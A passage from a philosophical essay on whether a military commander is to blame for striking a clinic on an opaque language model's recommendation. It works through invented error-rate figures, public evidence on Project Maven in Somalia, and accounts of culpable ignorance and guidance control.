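A good overall record can hide a high error rate in one kind of case. Suppose an army has followed up 1,000 of the model's strike recommendations and found 50 of them wrong, an error rate of 5%. Its analysts then sort the cases by the age of the records on each site. The model was wrong about 40 of the 200 sites with old records (20%) and 10 of the 800 with recent records (1.25%). Suppose too that the file on the clinic is old, dating from when the building was a telephone exchange.

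The 5% figure is accurate, but the commander should not use it, because she knows, or can find out from the date of the record, that this site belongs to a group in which one recommendation in five is wrong.

She can reduce the risk by checking. Let an independent check, such as a patrol with a view of the building, catch 90% of the wrong sites and mistakenly reject 5% of the right ones. Let another check rely on the same database as the model, so that it catches only 10% of the wrong sites, while also rejecting 5% of the right ones. Applied to all 200 old-record sites, they give these results:

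| Check | Wrong sites that pass | Right sites that pass | Chance that a site which passes is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Independent | 4 | 152 | 2.6% |
| Same database | 36 | 152 | 19% |

An officer who has run the second check can truthfully report that he has verified the target. The risk has barely changed.

Goldman proves the general point behind this. When a second adviser agrees with the first, the listener should ask how likely that agreement was if the claim is true, and how likely if it is false. The ratio between the two tells her how much the agreement is worth:

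P(second agrees | first agrees, claim true) ÷ P(second agrees | first agrees, claim false)

A blind follower agrees whether or not the claim is true, so both probabilities are 1, their ratio is 1, and his agreement doesn't change the odds. The same holds for a follower who agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as he is just as likely to agree when the claim is false. In the invented case, the odds that an old-record site is a genuine target start at 160 to 40, or 4 to 1. The independent check passes 95% of genuine targets and 10% of other sites, a ratio of 9.5, so passing it raises the odds to 38 to 1. The check on the same database passes 95% and 90%, a ratio of about 1.06, so passing it raises the odds only to about 4.2 to 1.

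A patrol is also a poor check if the commander asks it only about the aerials, because both kinds of building have them and the ratio is again close to 1. But an adviser can add something without starting from scratch. Goldman points out that a second expert may hear the first one's reasons, think of objections the first never considered, and agree only after answering them. An analyst could treat the model's recommendation this way, though he is unlikely to discover that a record is out of date if he reads nothing else.

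Real records are seldom as large as this one. Finding 40 errors in 200 cases gives a fairly precise estimate of the true error rate, between about 15% and 26%. If the analysts narrowed the group to old records on buildings with their own generators, they might be left with ten cases and two errors. The observed rate would still be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The commander wants a figure for buildings as similar to hers as possible, but closer matches leave fewer cases to count. Even the closest matches can't give her an error rate for this one building, because it either is a command post or is not.

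### How much evidence is enough

The commander can't judge whether a 2.6% chance of error is low enough without considering the consequences of a mistake. If the model were recommending a road for an empty supply truck, a 20% chance might be acceptable because a mistake would only cause an hour's delay, but a mistake about the clinic would kill the people in it.

A crude calculation shows how the stakes affect the decision, and how a different estimate of the risk can change it even when the commander's values stay the same. Suppose she thinks destroying a clinic is ten times as bad as destroying a command post is good. If she wants the good to outweigh the harm on average, she should strike only when the odds that the site is genuine are higher than 10 to 1. At the overall error rate of 5%, the odds are 19 to 1, so she would strike. For a site with an old record, the odds are 4 to 1, so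 she should hold her fire. After the independent check they are 38 to 1, and the strike is acceptable again by this standard.

Many people will find this calculation repellent, with some reason. It weighs the deaths of patients against military gains at a fixed rate, whereas on most moral views, killing people who threaten nobody needs a much stronger justification than failing to kill enemy officers. On those views, a commander would need better odds than the calculation suggests. The odds would still matter, because no army could fight if it had to be certain of every target.

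Who bears the risk also matters. The patients and nurses would bear nearly all the harm from a mistaken strike, and they have no say in the decision. If the commander waits, the danger falls on her own soldiers, whom the officers in the building may be about to shell. That danger, if there is good reason to believe in it, may justify acting on less evidence than she would like. But she is tempted to give it more weight just because she knows the soldiers by name. An army that sets its acceptable error rate only by the harm that mistakes do to the army will set it too high.

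Whether it is reasonable to rely on the advice also depends on how easily the commander can get more evidence. If a patrol can see the gate and the officers will stay for another twenty minutes, it is hard to justify not asking the patrol, even about a site with a recent record and an error rate of 1.25%. If the nearest patrol is two hours away, the commander has to weigh the remaining risk against the consequences of letting the officers go.

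### Spending judgment where it counts

No commander can check everything this thoroughly. Wood and Rebera (2026) start from this limit in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They describe judgment as a resource that runs down with fatigue, stress and overload, and takes time to restore. Experienced officers use less of it than beginners do on the same decision.

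Wood and Rebera argue that commanders should, by default, not use opaque systems. A commander should turn to one only if she would otherwise run out of judgment for the decisions still ahead of her, and if no transparent system or colleague could take over some of the load. In their example, enemy forces are gathering and she can handle the threats she sees, but a second front or sabotage behind her lines would overwhelm her. She might then let an opaque system sort surveillance images, or launch interceptors at incoming missiles within limits she has set. Wood and Rebera also offer a rough test for afterwards. On a scale from 100 to 0, a commander who has delegated tasks should finish the day with almost no judgment left, and if she has plenty, she delegated too early.

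They also think that how far an officer may rely on a system depends on how well she knows it. An officer who has no idea what mistakes it makes ought not to use it, while one who has some idea can use it within tight limits on time and place. They want officers to get to know a system as they would a new colleague, learning when it is near the limit of what it can do. They think people are good at noticing things that no rule covers and can apply this skill to the system itself. In their example, an image-recognition program flags an unarmed man as a threat, but a person looks at the video and sees no weapon, so no action follows.

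This advice is sensible, and the idea that judgment is scarce fits the invented figures. Sending patrols to all 200 sites with old records would catch 36 wrong targets, or one for every five or six visits. Sending them to the 800 sites with recent records would catch 9, or one for every 89 visits. A commander with few patrols can reasonably approve most recommendations based on recent records after a lighter check, which leaves her people and attention for those based on old records.

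But practised intuition is a weaker test of whether she may trust a particular recommendation than Wood and Rebera suggest. People learn when to trust a colleague by finding out when he was wrong. If nobody ever learns what the building was, an officer could work with the model for a year and grow more confident in it without getting better at spotting its mistakes. Wood and Rebera also note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version, so her army may be about to replace the model she is getting to know. The man without a weapon is an easy case because the video showed the mistake, whereas the aerials, the guard and the generator at the clinic all seem to support the recommendation.

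A commander also finds it hard to gauge this resource in herself, because she has to use her judgment to notice that it is failing, and tired people are often the last to notice. Wood and Rebera answer that superiors should take the decision away from an officer who is not fit to make it. A good superior would do so, but only if he is less tired than the officer.

### What the public evidence shows

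Whether a commander can reasonably rely on advice without seeing its grounds depends heavily on the source's track record. Very little evidence about track records is public, and the best of it concerns image recognition.

In November 2026 Airwars, which records civilian deaths in war, published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of the first years of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven Smart System. Early Maven used computer vision to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage. According to Shabibi, it reached American special forces in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm there.

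Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars documented 64 alleged American strikes in Somalia and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. The share of strikes in which civilians were reportedly killed or injured rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

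Much of the rise in deaths reflects the larger number of strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. That increase can't be confidently attributed to Maven, because the rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. The Pentagon also keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without it. The study therefore doesn't show that Maven made targeting worse, though it does count against claims, based on public evidence, that Maven made targeting safer. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept, which also published the study, that Maven's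 technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the figures don't support that claim.

*Bot Mutiny* also reports accuracy figures from *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. In new terrain and uncertain conditions, the first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time, and sometimes less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there, but they show how far a system's performance can fall in unfamiliar conditions. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than more prominent wars, and Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". That may have been true for the Americans, but Somali families under the drones faced the same risks as families anywhere else.

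A 2019 strike shows how a correct detection can mislead. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Shabibi reports, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat, who was being driven home by two friends, lost an arm, and both friends died. Detecting the vehicle would count as a success on a test of detection, but it did not establish whether the people inside were a threat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, so outsiders cannot agree on how to count this case in Maven's track record.

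The facts about a strike sometimes become public. Airwars describes American strikes in Iraq for which an official publicly said that Maven's computer vision had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The US now releases even less information about its strikes in Somalia. DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*, counts 106 strikes that the US command for Africa has acknowledged this year, and notes that in 2025 the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible harm to civilians.

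None of this evidence is about language models. An image-recognition program identifies something narrow, such as a truck in a picture, and a person can often check the result by looking at the same picture. A language model that labels a building a command post has combined many reports into a judgment about what people are doing inside, and it can go wrong at any step. Its error rate could be lower or higher than early Maven's, and there is no way to guess which from the Somali figures.

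Armies may secretly hold better records of a model's accuracy, and a commander who has seen such a record for cases like hers can rely on the model as far as the record warrants. Without one, she should treat the error rate as unknown. She can still use the model to decide where to send a patrol, but its advice is a poor basis for a missile strike on a building that nobody has looked at.

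## Whether ignorance of the grounds excuses the commander

A commander orders a strike on a building that a language model has identified as a command post, but the building is a clinic. She says afterwards, truthfully, that she did not know it was a clinic and had no way of seeing why the model identified it as a command post. Her ignorance about the clinic may excuse her if it was not her own fault, but her ignorance of the model's grounds is a weaker defence than it seems and can even count against her.

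### What she has to be aware of

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a treadmill example to illustrate awareness of an act, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. A commander can have all four kinds of awareness while knowing nothing about the grounds for a model's advice.

Suppose a commander attacks a building on a model's advice, not knowing that it is a clinic. Seeing the model's grounds might not have revealed the mistake. If she had seen that the model relied on radio traffic and aerials, she might have found those grounds convincing and attacked anyway. She could also have discovered the mistake without seeing the grounds, for example if a medic had radioed before she fired to say that he was standing in a ward full of patients.

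The commander lacks only a fact about the building, so learning the grounds for the advice would not change her understanding of the strike's moral significance. Some philosophers think a person must believe her act is wrong to be blameworthy for it, while others think she need only be aware of the features that make it wrong, such as the presence of patients.

Knowing that something might go wrong is not enough to make a commander responsible for the consequences, since nearly every action carries that possibility. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, responsibility on most accounts depends on whether the person foresaw, or could have foreseen, an increased risk of the harm. Firing a missile into a building that nobody has checked plainly increases the risk to any patients inside, and the commander can see this without knowing how the model works.

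The commander also knows that she could refuse, wait or call the patrol. (Whether she actually could is a question about her freedom.) Carolina Sartorio doubts that people must know they have alternatives to be blameworthy. A man who shoots someone out of revenge seems blameworthy even if he has learned that somebody would have made him shoot had he not chosen to, as long as this knowledge played no part in his decision.

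The commander cannot escape blame just by saying that she was never sure the building was a clinic. In an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman has no good reason to trust the chemist, so he does not strictly know that the powder is arsenic, although he correctly believes it is. He is as much to blame as if he had known. The same is true of a commander who fires on a building that she believes is a clinic because of a rumour.

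### Being mistaken and knowing that one cannot tell

In *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, Guerrero (2007) points out that people can be ignorant of a fact in different ways. Some have never thought about it, some have thought about it and reached a false belief, and some have thought about it and still do not know what to believe. A person who acts without knowing what to believe is taking a chance.

Two commanders might approve the strike without knowing what the building is. One was told by her instructors that the model never confuses clinics with command posts, and she believes it. The other knows that it sometimes does, and that she cannot tell whether it has done so this time. The first commander resembles John, who thought the treadmill button was a light switch. The second is more like a driver who crosses a junction with her eyes shut. If she has no good enough reason to take such a serious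 risk, she is reckless, which is usually worse than being mistaken.

A commander who could not see the grounds for the advice lacked one way of finding a mistake. But if she knew this when she approved the strike, the opacity of the advice can also count against her, because her awareness suggests that she knew she was risking other people's lives on advice that might be wrong.

Guerrero's main example is Douglas, who wonders whether it is wrong to kill a pig for dinner. He thinks hard about whether pigs matter morally in a way that would make it wrong, but cannot decide. He kills the pig because he likes pork, though he has other food he would enjoy. Guerrero blames Douglas for killing the pig when he knew he did not know whether it mattered in that way, but not for his ignorance, because the question is difficult and he made a reasonable effort to answer it. On Guerrero's principle, a person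 in that position is blameworthy unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to kill.

Guerrero lists several related rules, which he finds plausible but does not defend at length. One of them, "Don't Know, Don't Shoot", applies to anyone who fires into a space without knowing whether it holds a living thing that matters morally. The rule needs adjusting for war, because the commander knows there are people in the building but does not know whether they are officers, whom most people think she may attack, or patients, whom she may not. The same reasoning still applies. Like Douglas's uncertainty, her inability to read the model is not her fault, but she is still open to blame for firing when she knew she could not tell which they were.

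If another commander fires just as blindly but hits a real command post, Guerrero's view implies that she was reckless too, though probably nobody will investigate her.

How much a commander must find out before she fires may depend on the harm a mistake would do. Guerrero imagines two people checking whether an abandoned house is empty. Jack is counting the town's inhabitants, and Jill is about to demolish the house. Jack need only knock, put his head round the door and shout. Jill ought to check every room, perhaps twice, because a mistake would kill someone. Guerrero allows that a few shouts might justify Jill in believing the house is empty without entitling her to demolish it. The commander may likewise have good enough reason to mark a building on her map as a command post, but not to fire a missile at it.

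There are limits to what anyone must consider. In another of Guerrero's cases, Clint turns on his kitchen light with one of two switches and, by some obscure route, causes two heart attacks in New York. Nobody could expect him to have thought of that. A language model's errors can be almost as strange, but the commander only has to foresee that the model may name the wrong building, not how it will make that mistake. About the most obvious question to ask before firing at a target is whether it holds people she may not kill.

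### The uncertainty of all war

A soldier could reply that commanders never know what they are hitting. If killing without knowing were blameworthy, nearly every shot in every war would be blameworthy, and an army that followed Guerrero's principle would lose to one that didn't.

Guerrero addresses a similar worry about driving, since no driver knows that she will not kill someone on the way to work. He suggests relaxing the principle so that it covers only people who are fairly uncertain, for example those with a confidence below 0.8. He is right that someone who is only 80% sure of not hitting anybody should not be driving, but neither should someone who is 99% sure. If she made 500 trips a year and her estimate was accurate, she would hit someone on about five of them. In war, however, a commander who could be 99% sure of every target would be doing very well. So no single confidence threshold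 suits both cases, and whether the risk is acceptable must depend largely on the reasons for taking it.

The principle allows for such reasons by exempting people who believe that something morally important compels them. Douglas has no such reason, but a soldier who fires at the muzzle flash that is killing his friends does, and he cannot wait to find out more. Guerrero takes "compelled" to mean that the person sees a decisive moral reason to act, all things considered, and he adds that what is necessary depends on her options at the time. The uncertainty of war therefore does not condemn every soldier who fires without being sure. It does little to help the commander, though, because her patrol can see the gate and she can hardly claim that she had to fire before asking the patrol.

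The exception could still be too generous, because it depends on what the commander believes, and officers in a battle easily come to believe that the next strike is vital. Guerrero guards against this by requiring a reasonable effort to think the matter through. In the clinic case, that effort would reveal that the commander's reason for hurrying, that the officers will leave within twenty minutes, also comes from the model. If the model is wrong about the building, there are no officers to leave, so she would be using one unchecked claim as her reason for not checking another.

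### The argument that almost nobody is to blame

The trusting commander honestly believed that the model did not make such mistakes, so she was not knowingly taking a chance. Most people would want to know whether she ought to have known better. A well-known argument, which Michael Zimmerman published in 1997, sets the standard for this so high that it would excuse her and most other people who do wrong. Rosen had explored scepticism about blame in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), and in 2004 he gave Zimmerman's argument a more sceptical conclusion.

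One of Zimmerman's examples is Perry, who comes upon a burning car and drags the trapped driver, Doris, to safety before it can explode. In doing so he paralyses her. It never occurred to him that a hasty rescue might do more harm than good. To find out whether Perry is to blame, or the trusting commander, the argument proceeds like this:

1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
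2. Nobody can simply decide what to believe. She can therefore be to blame for her ignorance only because of something she did or failed to do earlier, which left her ignorant.
3. Blame for that earlier act has the same requirements as blame for any other. She must have known that it was wrong, all things considered, or have been to blame for not knowing.
4. If she did not know, the search moves back to whatever caused that ignorance, and so on.
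5. The search can end in blame only at an act that she did while consciously believing that she ought not to do it.

According to this argument, all blame originates in akrasia, or acting against one's own judgment, so a commander who has never done so is blameless.

If ignorance excuses unless it stems from an earlier knowing fault, many people would be excused. Suppose the commander missed the training session on the model's weaknesses. If she knew she ought to attend, she may be to blame for what followed. But if she sincerely thought that planning the next day's supply convoy mattered more, she is not to blame, unless that opinion itself stems from an earlier knowing fault. People who cut corners seldom think they are doing wrong, all things considered, because they think it will probably be fine. Zimmerman infers that blameworthiness is much rarer than we suppose. Rosen argues that nobody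 can be confident of it in any particular case, because a person who acts against her judgment looks just like one who persuaded herself at the last moment that the act was justified.

The argument may excuse even a commander who knew the risk. Bjornsson, in *Explaining Away Epistemic Skepticism*, describes Wrongheaded Vera, who is aware that a vase might be standing outside a museum door. She thinks she is entitled to risk damaging it, since a museum that leaves fragile things there has only itself to blame. A commander could likewise reason that if the army supplies a model that mistakes clinics for command posts, that is the army's problem. Because the commander does not think she is doing wrong, the argument implies that she is blameworthy only if she earlier took what she believed to be an unjustifiable risk of forming a mistaken moral opinion. Most people would think she is clearly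 to blame, which is a strong reason to suspect that one of the argument's steps is false.

Guerrero rejects step 1, arguing that Douglas and the reckless commander are to blame for killing while they knew they were ignorant, even though they are not to blame for the ignorance itself. This reply doesn't apply to the trusting commander, who didn't know she was ignorant of anything.

Rosen's doubts about particular cases are easier to answer. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, observes that people sometimes admit that they knew better, feel guilty even while they act, or hide what they are doing. If an officer ticked a box confirming that she had read a warning she had not opened, she probably knew that she should have read it. FitzPatrick concedes that concealment may show only that she expected others to disapprove. But it is still evidence, and the many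 records a military headquarters keeps may contain it.

Zimmerman has since narrowed his claim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote in 2017 that his original argument concerned only the kind of blameworthiness that is supposed to justify punishment. The narrower claim is easier to accept, because someone might reasonably think both that an officer should not be punished unless she knowingly did wrong at some point and that the nurses' families may resent her carelessness.

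### Skipped training, an unread warning and an unasked question

Holly Smith, whose work on this subject began in 1983, coined the term "benighting act" for an earlier act or omission by which a person leaves herself ignorant when she later acts. If John is to blame because he didn't read the booklet, his failure to read it is the benighting act. A commander has many opportunities to commit benighting acts before she sees the recommendation.

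A commander might be ignorant of the model's errors because she skipped training. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) describes a lifeguard, Anne, who pulls a drowning infant out of a pool and performs standard resuscitation. The infant dies, but would have survived if Anne had used the special procedure for infants. Anne did not know the procedure because she had left her training ten minutes early to smoke, aware that she might miss something important. A commander who slipped out of a session on the model's errors would be in much the same position. She could be culpable for her ignorance without knowing what the instructor was going to say, as long as she knew he might say something important.

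The commander might also have failed to read a warning about old data, and whether she is to blame depends largely on why. FitzPatrick cites a case of Smith's in which a medical journal reports a side effect, but a nurse accidentally throws the issue away before the doctor sees it. The doctor ought to have known about the side effect but is not to blame for not knowing. An army that sent its warning to an unused mailbox, or buried it among two hundred other notices, could hardly blame the commander for missing it. But if she left it unopened because she suspected it would stop her using the model, she has what Thomas Aquinas called affected ignorance, in which a person chooses not to know in order to have an excuse. Even a defender of the regress argument could usually blame her for that, because people who deliberately stay ignorant generally know that they shouldn't.

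A commander might also approve a strike without asking how old the record on the building was. FitzPatrick discusses a doctor who orders a transfusion of the wrong blood type because it did not occur to her to recheck the chart. He is inclined to excuse her if she had never had such a lapse before, but not if she knew she was forgetful and had asked nobody to back her up, perhaps out of embarrassment. The same reasoning counts against excusing a commander who knows that she stops asking questions after a night without sleep, because she could have told a staff officer to read her the date of every record before she approved a strike.

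Manuel Vargas objects that tracing often leads back to a time when nobody could have foreseen the result. His example is Jeff, a schoolboy who makes himself into a jerk because jerks seem to do well with girls. Years later, he is rude to employees he is laying off. Vargas says we blame him for this, although as a schoolboy he could not reasonably have foreseen it. We must either stop blaming people like Jeff or give up the idea that people are responsible only for consequences they could have foreseen.

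John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that Jeff only needed to foresee that he would treat some people badly at some point, which he could have done. Their reply is less helpful in the case of a commander who skipped her training two years ago, when the model only drafted requests for spare parts. She could have foreseen that she would make some mistake with the software, but a wrong part number is very different from a burning clinic. If foreseeing "something bad" were enough, the foresight requirement would exclude almost nothing.

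But blame need not go back that far. Once the army began using the model to recommend targets, the commander knew that she was approving strikes with a system she had never been trained to use. Her blame probably rests on the careless decision she made then, when the danger was easy to foresee, whereas Jeff may never have had such an obvious occasion to notice what he had become.

It is less clear how far a commander who is to blame for the omission is also to blame for the deaths. Suppose two officers are equally careless in skipping the same session, but only one later receives a mistaken recommendation and acts on it. Guerrero argues that two people who know equally little, and have done equally little to find out, can still differ in blame, because one of them goes on to act dangerously in her ignorance. That fits the commander, who had a new duty to find out once she was about to fire.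 Some philosophers nevertheless think that even culpable ignorance partly excuses a person, so she deserves less blame than someone who killed the patients knowingly. This seems right, and few people would blame a careless commander as much as a murderous one.

### Whether she could have known better

The commander is easiest to blame for the three omissions if she knew at the time that she was doing wrong. According to several replies to the regress argument, she can be to blame even if she did not know this.

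FitzPatrick bases his reply on Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Potter sincerely thinks his treatment of the town's poor families is acceptable. He has never knowingly neglected to examine his opinions, but has brushed aside everyone who disagreed with him. FitzPatrick thinks Potter's ignorance is plainly his own fault, because he had the ability and the opportunity to learn better and failed to out of arrogance, complacency and self-indulgence. Potter knew in general how to test an opinion, since he would never have relied for stock market advice on a single firm of analysts with a stake in the answer, but he did not apply this to morality. For FitzPatrick, ignorance is culpable if a person could reasonably have been expected to avoid or correct it and failed to do so through weakness of will (akrasia) or vices of this kind.

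The trusting commander may have a similar gap in her thinking. If an informant told her that a building was a command post, she would ask when he had last been there. She has known since she was a lieutenant that old reports get people killed. If she doesn't ask how old the model's information is, because its report is well written and appears on an official screen, she is failing to use what she already knows. It seems fair to expect her to ask, even if nobody has taught her about language models.

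Neil Levy objects that we can reasonably expect people to do something only if they could have done it for reasons they themselves recognised. Potter sees no reason to listen to his critics, so he could have corrected his opinions only by luck. The objection has some force in the commander's case if everything she had heard about the model gave her reason to trust it. It has much less if she already knew from another setting why sources should be questioned, as an officer who routinely questions informants does.

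George Sher goes further and argues that people can be responsible for a wrong they were unaware of. In his example, Alessandra leaves her dog in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school. This usually takes a few minutes, but this time she has to sort out a complicated dispute, forgets the dog for several hours, and finds it unconscious. She did not knowingly take a risk, and she is not callous about animals, but most people blame her. Philosophers who share Sher's view hold that a person can be to blame if she should have been aware of something and had the ability and a fair opportunity to be aware of it. A commander who read the warning about old records in spring and forgot it one night in autumn, with three attacks under way, could be to blame on the same basis.

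Levy replies that nobody can remember something by deciding to, because she would already need to have it in mind. Whether the commander remembers the warning that night is therefore partly a matter of chance, which seems a poor basis for blame. Fernando Rudy-Hiller, who used to defend a view like Sher's, now thinks that a person is to blame for forgetting only if she was aware that she was at risk of forgetting and knew how to prevent it. This condition suits military life well, since soldiers know that tired people forget things and use checklists for that reason. Blaming a commander for not using a checklist is easier to justify than blaming her because a thought did not occur to her.

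Other philosophers base blame on what an act shows about a person's concern for others. On this view, the commander is to blame if she failed to ask because she did not care enough about the people in the building. One test is whether she would have called the patrol at once if some of her own soldiers might have been sheltering there. If so, she knew how to be careful but did not think these strangers were worth the trouble. If she would have forgotten even then, we can learn little about her values from her lapse. Matthew Talbert, who holds a view of this kind, warns that people tend to see ill will where there was only forgetfulness, especially once they know how much harm it did. People who know that the clinic burned will therefore find it hard to believe that the commander was merely tired.

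### Mistakes about facts and mistakes about morality

So far the commander's ignorance has mostly concerned facts. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, argue that blameless ignorance of facts excuses people in a way that ignorance of morality does not. If you put arsenic in a guest's tea because you reasonably took it for sugar, you have a good excuse. Ayn, an employer in one of their examples, has no such excuse for exploiting her workers, because she knows what she demands of them and what it does to them but fails to see that it is wrong. In their view, we are morally required to respond to things like other people's suffering, whether or not we label our acts "wrong". They therefore reject step 1 of the regress argument when the ignorance is moral.

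Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, denies that moral ignorance excuses. Rosen and Zimmerman hold that moral and factual ignorance should count equally. If it is unfair to blame someone for a factual mistake that was not her fault, it seems just as unfair to blame her for a moral mistake she could not help, such as one drilled into her from childhood. FitzPatrick agrees with them, but thinks that moral mistakes are usually a person's own fault.

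A commander who attacks the clinic may be mistaken about a fact, because she thinks it is a command post, or about morality, because she knows it is a clinic but thinks that treating enemy wounded makes it a fair target. Opaque advice also produces cases that are harder to classify. Suppose the commander knows that the model is wrong about one in five sites with old records, and considers this an acceptable risk for the people inside. She is right about the odds but mistaken about how much those people matter, so on Alvarez and Littlejohn's view her sincerity does not excuse her.

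This conclusion seems right when the commander could have reduced a one-in-five risk with a radio call. It is harder to extend to every risk, because thoughtful people disagree about how much danger an army may impose on civilians. Guerrero does not blame a hypothetical president who consults every kind of expert about a law and thinks about it as carefully as she can, but still gets it wrong. A commander who accepts a small remaining risk after similar care has a reasonable claim to the same treatment, even if her standard was slightly too low.

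### The same commander in three versions

To see how much these disagreements matter in practice, we can vary what the commander in the clinic case has heard and what she can find out, while keeping everything else fixed. In each version, her instructors have assured her that testers tried the model thoroughly on buildings of this kind. She approves the strike, and she knows of nothing that makes it too urgent for a short delay.

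- **Warned:** She has since read a notice saying that the model is often wrong when records are old. She can see that this record is old, thinks the risk is acceptable, and does not call the patrol.
- **Unwarned but able to ask:** She has seen no such notice. A staff officer could tell her the date of the record, and the patrol could describe the visitors, but it does not occur to her to ask.
- **Unwarned and unable to ask:** She has seen no notice, the software shows no dates, and nobody who could tell her more is within reach.

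| View | Warned | Unwarned but able to ask | Unwarned and unable to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regress argument | Excused, unless she thought the strike wrong or an earlier knowing wrong led her to think it acceptable | Excused, unless an earlier knowing wrong explains her ignorance | Excused, with the same exception |
| Guerrero | To blame for taking a known risk | Probably to blame, because the stakes required her to ask | Excused |
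| FitzPatrick | To blame | To blame if she failed to ask through complacency or a similar vice | Excused |
| Sher and others on responsibility without awareness | To blame | To blame if she should have thought of asking and could have | Excused |
| Views based on moral concern | To blame if she accepted the risk because she cared too little about the people inside | Depends on whether her silence shows indifference or only a lapse | Excused |

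A commander who had no warning and nobody to ask can be excused on every view. Only the regress argument makes it so easy to excuse a commander who was warned, which is a good reason to reject it as an account of all blame. The views disagree mainly about a commander who could have asked someone but did not. Whether she is excused depends on details that this description leaves out, such as whether she routinely questions human informants, how tired she was, and whether she would have asked if her own soldiers had been at risk.

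Whether the commander who could not ask is to blame depends heavily on her instructors' assurance. Without it, and with no track record to go by, she would have no good reason to think that the model can tell a clinic from a command post. If she realised this, she would know that she could not tell them apart either, and would be in much the same position as Douglas with the pig. Nobody could blame her for failing to ask, since there was nobody to ask. But she could have held her fire, and on Guerrero's principle she would be to blame for firing unless she reasonably believed that something as serious as an attack on her soldiers compelled her to.

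## Whether the commander could have refused the advice

Even a commander with no warning and nobody to ask could have held her fire, but we can fairly criticise her for firing only if holding fire was a real option. Nobody forced her to fire, whereas somebody might have forced John to act in the gym. But a headquarters can give an officer the right to refuse and still leave her little chance to use it.

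### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza (2012) give the best-known account of the control that responsibility requires in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a book first published in 1998. They call this kind of control guidance control. A person has it over an act if the act comes from her own decision process and that process responds to reasons. The process must be able to recognise reasons against the act and to act on them, though they demand more of the first ability than of the second.

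In *A Problem for Guidance Control*, Todd and Tognazzini (2008) illustrate these demands with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. Whether she controlled the purchase depends on what she would have done at other prices. She should be able to see that $5 million is too much. If she would see this but would happily pay $6 million, her decision process is too erratic for her to be responsible, because the reasons she recognises have to form an understandable pattern. The requirement for acting on reasons is looser, since there need only be one possible situation in which she would see a sufficient reason not to buy and refrain because of it.

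If the commander who ordered the strike on the clinic would have cancelled it on hearing a medic on the radio, or on seeing her own soldiers next door on the map, then her decision was open to reasons, however rushed it was. An officer who would have approved anything on the screen fails this test, though we may still blame her for getting into that habit.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fischer and Ravizza are among the philosophers who deny that responsibility depends on the freedom to do otherwise. On this account, a commander can be responsible for approving a strike even if her refusal would not have stopped it. Suppose a general would have ordered the strike himself if she had refused. If she did not know this and approved the strike because the recommendation convinced her, she is as responsible as she would have been if the general had not been ready to order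 it.

Opaque advice can weaken guidance control by hiding the reasons against an act. Todd and Tognazzini describe a similar problem in a man, Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot see that your pain is a reason not to slap you. His decision process responds to reasons in general, so Fischer and Ravizza seem committed to saying that he controlled the slap. Yet it seems unfair to blame him if he could not recognise the reason against slapping you. Todd and Tognazzini suggest also requiring that the person's decision process be able to recognise the actual reason against the act.

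The commander has no such blind spot, since she would respond at once to news of patients in the building, but the recommendation doesn't mention them. Whether she meets the further requirement depends on what we include in her decision process. If the process consists only of reading the recommendation and choosing, it could not have revealed the patients, but it could have if it also includes calling a patrol. The wider description seems fairer when she can reach a patrol, because she decides most other things by asking for reports.

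When she can reach nobody, she cannot recognise the presence of patients as a reason against the strike. But she still knows she cannot tell what the building is, and she can act on that. Opaque advice therefore takes away much of her control over whether she hits a clinic, but much less of her control over whether she risks hitting one.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski 2025) discusses a case that seems to offer the commander a fuller excuse. Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects a job applicant named April because an accredited computer system recommends it. He reasonably believes the system is unbiased, but it is biased against Black women. Kozlovski agrees with the philosophers who devised the case that Herbert is not directly to blame for the discrimination, and adds that Herbert also cannot explain it and has in effect become a messenger for the system.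 This is convincing about the discrimination, but Herbert had the final say. If he could have read April's application himself, he still has to answer for not doing so.

Kozlovski's account also implies that an organisation such as an army cannot make someone responsible for a system just by declaring her responsible. She needs suitable training, and the system must make it feasible for her to act on that responsibility.

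### A thousand targets in five seconds

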